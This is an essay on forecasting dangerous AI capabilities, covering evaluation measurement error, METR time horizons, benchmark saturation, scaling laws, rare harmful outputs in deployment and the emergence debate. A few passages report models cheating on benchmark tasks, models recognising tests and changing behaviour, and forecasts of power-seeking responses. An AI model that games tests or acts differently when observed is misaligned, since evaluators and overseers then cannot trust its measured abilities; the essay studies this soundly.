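Weather forecasters start from measurements of wind, temperature and pressure. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities start from test results, which depend on the tasks, on how the testers set up the model and on how they score it. A forecast can therefore be months out before any time has passed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a test score as

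Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's capability, h is a particular version of a test and ε is random error. The letter p stands for the prompts and software around the model, r for the amount of computation the model may use while answering, and j for the judge or scoring procedure. The forecaster wants to know θ but observes only Y, and a change in p, r or j can change Y even if the model stays the same.

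### What a test can miss

Weak elicitation means a poor choice of p or too small an r. A model that gets few attempts, no tools and little computation may fail at tasks it could do under better conditions, so its score is closer to a lower bound on its ability than to an estimate of it. Costa notes that scores at a fixed computing budget can understate models' abilities and rank models wrongly. An attacker with more money or patience than the testers may get more out of the same model.

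Measured capability also depends on how precisely the task is specified. When METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, AI agents given very precise specifications had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra thought agents seemed to have a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on tasks specified that well, about three doublings above METR's estimate.

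Developers can also improve a model after others have tested it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. It then trained the same base network to reason at length before answering, which produced R1, and released an updated R1 in May 2025. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) rates V3 at −0.73 and the updated R1 at 0.76 on a scale of mathematical ability. That gain is larger than the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from the same half-year, which is rated at −2.00. Even a perfect measurement of V3 could have missed how much DeepSeek would improve it within five months.

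Scoring becomes difficult when models cheat. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that models are also typically aware when they are being tested and can change their behaviour in response.

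Another source of error is that outsiders can usually test only released models. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, for example, covers public models. If a developer's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and capability doubles every four months, a forecast based on public models starts one doubling too low.

Access to the developer removes only part of this error. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence from Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other forecasters cannot use it. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

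Most of these errors make AI look weaker than it is, and repeating the same test does not average them out. The error budget above treats the starting error as equally likely to be high or low, so a forecaster who knows that the elicitation was weak should also raise the central estimate.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It is saturated when several models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. One survey found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

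A test gives little information about a model's METR time horizon once the model completes almost all of its tasks. Under the formula for the time horizon, the statistical information from one attempt at a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of completing the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and 0.0099 when p is 99 percent, so a hundred tasks that the model completes 99 percent of the time give about as much information as four that it completes half the time.

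METR's test has few very difficult tasks. Metavert reports that only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cotra counted 19 tasks above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. METR's interval for the model's time horizon extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below it, because the model failed too few tasks to show how much better it might be. METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" in a quote published by the newsletter Understanding AI.

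New tasks are expensive to make. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa of METR explained that his team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars and had already spent over $150,000. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score is therefore a doubtful starting point for forecasting how well AI will do work that depends on judgement.

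### Estimating capability from solved tasks

When two models both get full marks, their transcripts may still show that one solved a problem directly while the other reached the same answer after false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether such differences reveal capability.

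The researchers simulated saturation with old data. They grouped models by half-year and tried to predict the capabilities of eight models from one half-year using seven or eight reference models from the half-year before. The questions came from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to at most 100 saturated questions. The researchers used the harder, unsaturated questions to measure each model's true capability, θ, with item response theory, which estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

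The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same question and predicts which came from the more capable model. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, in case it is biased toward the first solution. Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities are known, show how the judge's preferences relate to differences in θ. Comparing a new model with the reference models then places it on the same scale.

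For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average θ of the reference models, had an error of 1.37, so pairwise judging had a skill score of 0.81. Asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time gave an error of 1.01. Pairwise judging is also cheap, at $55 to $105 for each half-year of models.

The baseline is easy to beat, however. It resembles a forecast of "no change" but is weaker because it uses the average of the older models instead of the best. Extending the recent growth in θ would have been a harder test. Pairwise judging's advantage also shrank under a stricter definition of saturation, which required eight reference models to solve a question. Its error rose from 19 to 65 percent of the baseline's, and in science it exceeded the baseline's.

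Pairwise judging worked best in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many visible steps. Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models usually keep that reasoning private, but in a coding test the judges still beat the baseline for all six closed models without seeing it.

The method failed when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 predicted the mathematical ability of three conventional models with a squared error of 0.24, but their error for five reasoning models was 6.20. They underestimated every reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts was only part of the problem. More transcripts might not have helped, because in some of the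 study's other tests additional questions reinforced the judge's bias and made its predictions worse.

The researchers also tested how the method ages, by predicting the science ability of early-2026 models from older and older reference models.

| Reference models from | Mean squared error | Typical error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10.39 | 3.2 |

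The last error is about three quarters of the gap between the weakest model of 2023 and the strongest of early 2026. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline with reference models from late 2024, but not with earlier ones. The errors were about as large when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones, so the difficulty seems to come from the difference between the two groups, regardless of which is stronger. A laboratory that relies on this method needs to keep measuring recent models on tests that are not yet saturated.

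### Errors in METR time horizons

METR publishes a 95 percent interval with each time horizon, but it calculates the interval by assuming that its statistical model is right. Nguyen and Fithian used a more flexible statistical model and got substantially different estimates for six older AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these estimates fell outside METR's intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AI models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

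They also found that when a model tried a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. Extra attempts at the same tasks therefore improve the estimate less than the same number of independent attempts would, and only adding new tasks can make up for this.

The human timings are a separate source of error. METR uses expert estimates for 29 percent of its tasks. For the others, it averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widens the intervals by 14 percent, while accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Both effects are smaller than the factor of 2.3 that a consistent bias in the timings could produce.

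METR's statistical choices affect its estimates more as the test saturates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The table converts these errors into doublings of the time horizon and into months of progress, assuming one doubling every four months.

| Source of error | Change in time horizon | Doublings | Months of progress |
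|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling mistake (METR) | down by up to 20% | up to 0.3 | up to 1.3 |
| Failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | up by 28–47% | 0.4–0.6 | 1.4–2.2 |
| Systematic error in human timings (ErnestScribbler) | factor of 2.3 either way | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Upper side of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra) | from 12 to 66 hours | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol (Metavert) | from 11.3 to over 270 hours | over 4.5 | over 18 |

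The standard time horizon also concerns tasks that a model completes only half the time. Someone worried about dependable cyberattacks might prefer the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. METR's estimates of it are less trustworthy because the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower parts cannot move separately. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations that a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent time horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that these figures are off by an order of magnitude.

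### Why the growth rate is more stable than the level

ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10 percent while the time horizons moved far more, because doubling time depends only on the slope of the line through the time horizons on a logarithmic scale. If every human timing is too short by the same factor, every time horizon is too short by that factor too, so all the points shift down by the same distance and the slope stays the same.

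An error that affects strong and weak models differently does change the slope. One such error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish faster than an ordinary professional, so the harder tasks would look shorter than they should. If the longest tasks looked half as long as they should and the shortest were unaffected, a rise that METR measures as ten doublings in 70 months would actually be eleven, and the doubling time would be 6.4 months instead of 7.

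The modelling mistake also inflated the estimates for recent models more than those for early ones. An error of 0.3 doublings in the newest model's estimate hardly affects a trend of twelve doublings since 2019, but it is about a tenth of the growth in a trend fitted to the last three doublings. Forecasters who rely on recent data to detect a change of pace are therefore more exposed to this kind of error.

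Replacing a test can also change the apparent growth rate. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). A seven-month doubling time would therefore become 5.8 months even though the models had not changed. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31. ErnestScribbler's result concerns errors in the human timings rather than differences between sets of tasks, so it does not rule out this effect.

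### Few independent measurements

A second measuring programme could reveal such errors, but most of the public evidence comes from METR. Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and 52 of its 71 quantitative results come from a single METR programme. These 52 results share tasks, scoring and statistical methods, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Costa selected the systems rather than listing every release, so the figures describe only this sample.

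The audit also found little data for forecasts that link capability to training compute. Of the systems audited, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 systems with published weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A trend line fitted to the seven systems with both measurements would describe mostly older models, and it could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or more generous testing.

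### What better evaluations can improve

If the threshold for a dangerous capability is D doublings away and each doubling takes T months, the capability arrives in D × T months. An error of e doublings in measuring the current level shifts the predicted date by e × T months, however distant the threshold. An error of d months in the doubling time shifts the date by D × d months, so the shift is larger for more distant thresholds.

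If the doubling time is four months, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts every forecast date by 4.8 months. A 10 percent error in the doubling time shifts the date by less than a month for a threshold two doublings away and by eight months for one twenty doublings away. The two errors are equal at twelve doublings, or four years ahead. On these numbers, measuring the current level more accurately would help most planning more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

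But the 10 percent describes how well researchers know the past growth rate. If a forecaster expects seven months per doubling and the true figure is four, the growth-rate error exceeds the level error after 1.6 doublings, or about six months. After that, measuring today's models perfectly would remove only the smaller part of the error.

Some level errors do not affect the forecast date. If a government sets its threshold at a METR time horizon of 100 hours, a uniform error in the human timings changes what "100 hours" means but not the date on which METR reports it. The error matters when someone has to decide which time horizon corresponds to a real danger, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. That decision requires tests that resemble the danger more closely, which timing more people on the existing tasks would not provide.

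More precise evaluations can still help with distant thresholds, because they let forecasters detect a change of pace sooner. Suppose testers measure six models spread evenly over a year, each with an independent error of half a doubling. The standard error of the growth rate is 0.05 doublings per month, about half the gap between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, so a year of data is just enough to tell them apart. If the testers halve the error of each measurement, six models spread over six months give the same precision. Forecasters can then correct their estimate of the growth rate half a year earlier, but only after the pace has changed.

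## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

A training run for a leading model is expensive, so developers first try out the design on small models and extrapolate the results with a scaling law. The same calculation can give a warning because it estimates a model's abilities before the model exists.

The developer first predicts the large model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of unfamiliar text. The developer then converts that loss into a score on a downstream task, which is a practical task such as writing a program.

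### From size and data to loss

The usual formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no text is fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from small models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

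In an invented example, E is 1.7 and both exponents are 0.3, so a tenfold increase in N or D halves the corresponding term. A small model's limited size adds 0.3 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.5, for a total loss of 2.5. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and therefore a hundred times the compute, has a loss of 1.7 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 2.1. A developer who estimates the exponents as 0.28 will predict 2.12, which is 1 percent too high.

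Real forecasts of loss can be about this good. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted a version of the formula to five small runs and accurately predicted the loss of runs that took 300 times as much compute. Their version also covers models trained on far more text than is efficient. It makes sense for a company to train this way if it wants a small model that is cheap to run.

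Longer extrapolations depend more on E, the loss floor, because the other two terms shrink, and nobody knows E for certain. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties with the idea, including the unknown floor.

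The formula also assumes that the large model uses the same methods as the small ones and benefits from them in the same way. Some improvements help little in small models, or even hurt, but become more valuable as compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who measured its benefit only in small runs would underestimate the large model.

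### From loss to task score

Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over a group of tasks follows

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are further constants that researchers fit to trained models. The curve gets steeper as the loss falls, so the same mistake in predicting the loss produces a larger mistake in the task error of a better model.

Scores on a single task often follow an S-shaped curve instead. They stay at the level of guessing, rise over a narrow range of loss and then level off. Suppose that a test has four possible answers to each question and that

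score = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(20 × (2.1 − L))

where σ is the logistic function. The table shows what happens if the loss forecast is 0.02 too high, as in the example above.

| True loss | True score | Forecast score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | almost none |
| 2.1 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 7.4 points |
| 1.9 | 98.7% | 98.0% | under 1 point |

A 1 percent error in the loss costs more than 7 points in the middle of the rise and almost nothing at either end.

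The error can be far larger if the developer doesn't know where the rise begins. Suppose the best small model, trained with about a fifteenth of the large model's compute, has a loss of 2.3 and scores 26.3 percent. If the rise were centred on a loss of 2.0 instead of 2.1, the same model would score 25.2 percent. On a test with 1,000 questions, the random error is about 1.4 points, so the developer cannot tell the two curves apart. But the large model would score 62.5 percent on the first curve and 33.9 percent on the second. Neither a perfect forecast of the loss nor many more small models that score at the level of guessing would remove this uncertainty.

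Forecasters of dangerous capabilities will often have to work from small models that can't yet do the dangerous task, since the forecast would be unnecessary if they could. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden rises in performance between smaller and larger models come from the choice of score.

### How far the forecasts have reached

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before the training run ended, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve short programming exercises from a test called HumanEval. It extrapolated from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI showed in detail and nearly as good for most of the others.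 The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Gadre and colleagues similarly kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points better than guessing. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted the average error over these tasks to within one percentage point. The forecast extrapolated to only 20 times the compute of the models it was based on, compared with 300 times for the loss, because they had to add a larger model to fit the relationship between loss and score. They also warn that the error on an individual task can be difficult to predict. Averaging helps because some of the forecasting errors on individual tasks cancel, but a dangerous capability is usually closer to one task than to an average of 17.

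Both selections excluded the tasks that small models could hardly do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) classified all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tasks by how scores changed with loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, closely followed the simple formula. As models improved, scores on the others fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend.

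The 39 percent measures how well a curve fits existing models, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. A jump that follows a regular S-shaped curve can still be hard to predict from smaller models. A task's classification can also change with the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in data from another group, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the other group's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregular tasks may therefore become predictable with better experiments, which would extend the practical limit.

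The relation between loss and test score also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues gave the same reading test to models trained on two different collections of web text. One collection seemed to give better scores for a given loss when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, and the other did when they measured it on computer code. A developer who changes the training data between the small models and the large one can't assume that the old relation still holds.

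In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the test scores of about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They reduced these scores to a few underlying abilities. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, but the relation between the abilities and the score on a new task is much the same across families. The researchers could therefore predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, from its scores on simpler tests. Nobody could measure those scores until GPT-4 existed, so the prediction had no lead time. To forecast a model that hasn't been trained yet, the researchers must also predict its abilities from its compute, and that prediction is uncertain because it depends on how efficient the model's family will be.

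### Forecasts during a training run

A developer can also forecast the rest of the large run from its first part, which requires less extrapolation. After 20 percent of the run, the forecast has to cover only a fivefold increase in compute.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used this setting to isolate the error in predicting scores from loss. They fitted a conventional S-shaped law to each of 66 tasks and gave it the true future loss, which no real forecaster would know. Its average error was still 3.56 percentage points. They then trained a neural network on 144 past training runs. The network had an average error of 1.99 points, using the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run and the losses on individual tokens, but no future data.

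The network has an advantage because an average loss hides differences between models. Two models can have the same average while one is better at ordinary words and the other at technical ones. The table shows some of the results as skill scores, measured against a reference forecast that gives every model the average score of earlier models on the same task.

| Test | Network's average error | Network's skill | Skill of conventional law given the true loss |
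|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a short scene (HellaSwag) | 0.5 points | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 1.9 points | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 2.0 points | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 5.3 points | 0.25 | 0.08 |

This reference is easy to beat, and repeating the last observed score would have been a harder test. Still, the network did much better than the conventional law while using less information, so some of the law's error came from the method rather than an intrinsic limit. The law's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of a familiar kind.

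General-purpose language models can also make such forecasts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed 11 of them the first 20 percent of each of 682 training runs, along with the settings and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. The reference forecast was the last observed value. The best models clearly beat it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with a skill of 0.70. The best skill was 0.43 on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, and 0.31 on runs that members of the public had posted online, often with sparse records.

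A program that extends the curve without any information about the experiment had a skill of 0.66 on pretraining. Measured against that program, the best language model's skill drops from 0.70 to about 0.12. On reinforcement learning, the curve-fitting programs reached only 0.13, so the language model's skill measured against them is higher, at about 0.34. Knowledge of how training works seems to be more useful when the curve is noisy.

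Skill also rose as the forecaster saw more of the run. In a smaller set of runs, the two strongest language models had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 after seeing 10 percent and 0.61 to 0.62 after seeing 20 percent. The curve-fitting program's skill rose from 0.18 to 0.48 between the same two points, and it was worse than the reference when it saw only 5 percent.

Warnings that a run would fail were much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 healthy ones. With 2 percent of the training budget left before a failure, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 10 percent left before the failure, the figure was between 61 and 67 percent. At a false-alarm rate of one in five, the best general method caught 41 percent of the failures.

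Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts of research agents, AI systems that run their own experiments to try to improve a score. Forecasters saw the early part of a single agent's progress on tasks from eight public sources, and none beat a forecast that the score would stay at its last observed value. An agent's score stays flat for long stretches and occasionally jumps, and the language models often predicted gains that never came. The language models did better when several agents worked on the same task. Their forecasts of the median final score had a skill of about 0.33, no better than a simple statistical method. Automated AI research is itself a dangerous capability, and these results suggest that forecasters should look at many attempts together when predicting it.

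### Rare behaviour in deployment

A model can also pass every test and still do something harmful once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) keeps the model fixed and extrapolates over the number of queries it receives. For each test query, the paper estimates the probability that the model will give a particular harmful response, which can be far too small for the response to appear in the test.

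The goal is to forecast the highest such probability among all the queries. This rises with the number of queries, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues used extreme value statistics, which hydrologists also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under this method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

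Suppose the highest probability is one in a billion among 100 test queries and one in a million among 1,000. Its negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries and about one in 60 among a million. A developer who read one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

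Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered instructions for making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power, at up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. If attackers learn from each other's successes, that assumption fails and the forecast is likely to be too low. The lead time can also be very short, since a service that receives a million queries a day will reach the thousandfold increase in the example on its first day.

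### Converting compute to calendar time

The training compute of leading models doubles every 5.3 months, or grows nearly fivefold a year. At exactly fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln 5, or about 2.9 years.

A forecast across that distance gives 2.9 years of warning only if the developer trains the small models that long before the large one. In practice, developers use the small models to choose the design of the next large model, so they train them shortly beforehand. Suppose a developer trains its small models in January, trains the large model from February to April, and spends May and June on further training and tests. A forecast at the end of January gives five months' notice of a release at the end of June. Using small models with a thousandth of the large model's compute, rather than a twentieth, would add hardly any notice and make the forecast less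 accurate. People outside the company get even less notice unless the developer shares the forecast.

To get the full 2.9 years, the developer would have to forecast a model whose design, training data and methods nobody has yet chosen. The constants it estimated from today's small models may not apply to that model.

### Why compute has become a poorer clock

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast this happens with the formula

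capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Within a family of models that share the same data and methods, b is constant, so the differences between the models determine k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mainly because k differed between the families. It also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, which is false in Davidson's example.

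Multiplying this gain by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in effective compute, which is the compute needed to reach the same capability with unchanged algorithms. The table assumes that actual compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5-fold | 34 months |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 16 months |
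| 50-fold | 250-fold | 10 months |

With a sixfold gain, the distance that seemed to require almost three years takes 16 months. Even if training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone would cover it in 31 months, and a forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would see no change.

Recent disclosures support the view that algorithms matter a lot. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He has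 since said, in a comment on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that several of them probably used less than 10^26. A threefold overestimate is equivalent to about eight months of growth at fivefold a year, so outsiders who forecast from compute may be wrong even about its current level.

Loss is a better guide than compute in one respect, because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms as well as larger runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses those gains. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the article in reply to Pachocki.

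OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the separate scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is about 16 months of progress at the average pace of leading models. A forecaster who predicted o3's capability from its exact pretraining loss, using the relationship seen in earlier models, would have missed most of this gain.

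For almost three years, OpenAI's progress came largely from training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming performance is a partial exception, but it covered only one kind of test, and GPT-4 predates the growth of reinforcement learning.

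Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models released since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the earlier line nine months past February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the later line gives almost 0.12. The data come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement. If the acceleration is real, the forecast would be off by about 0.1 after nine months, five times the 0.02 that moved the invented test score by 7 points.

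## The dispute over emergent capabilities

Forecasting from small models is hardest when none of them can do the task at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They added that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

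"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a simple arithmetic test, with problems such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations, at which point scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did not rise sharply until about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

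Such jumps have misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM kept GPT-3's general design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, and it scored clearly better than chance.

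Different models can gain the same ability at different amounts of compute. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A threshold seen in one family of models is therefore an unreliable predictor of the threshold in the next.

### Sudden, unpredicted and unpredictable

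The word "emergent" combines three claims that need different evidence. An ability is sudden if performance rises over a narrow range of scale, which a graph can show. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, which is a fact about the forecasters. It is unpredictable if no measurement of the smaller models could have revealed it, which is much harder to establish. Water, for example, starts to boil suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. PaLM's success on Word in Context was sudden and unpredicted, but better tests of GPT-3 might have revealed it in advance.

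Some researchers use the word "emergence" more broadly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also discusses claims that models acquire abilities nobody specifically trained them for, and that they form internal "world models" by learning to predict text. It points out that no theory can yet predict which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a change in the network's internal structure.

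### The argument that jumps come from the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the models.

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p and the errors are independent, it scores about p^n.
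4. A test with few questions usually records a very small success rate as zero.
5. Researchers test only a few large models, so their graphs may skip the steep part of the curve.

Smooth improvement can then look like a jump. The errors are not really independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. The table assumes a task with ten steps, all of which must succeed.

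| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.5 to 0.8 makes 60 percent fewer errors per step but still fails the task about nine times out of ten. A further rise to 0.95 is half as large, but it increases the success rate on the task from 0.11 to 0.60.

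A small test would usually miss the beginning of this rise. At a success rate of 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. With 100 attempts, the tester would see no successes about nine times out of ten and would probably conclude that the ability was absent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. As model size increased, the share of exactly right answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

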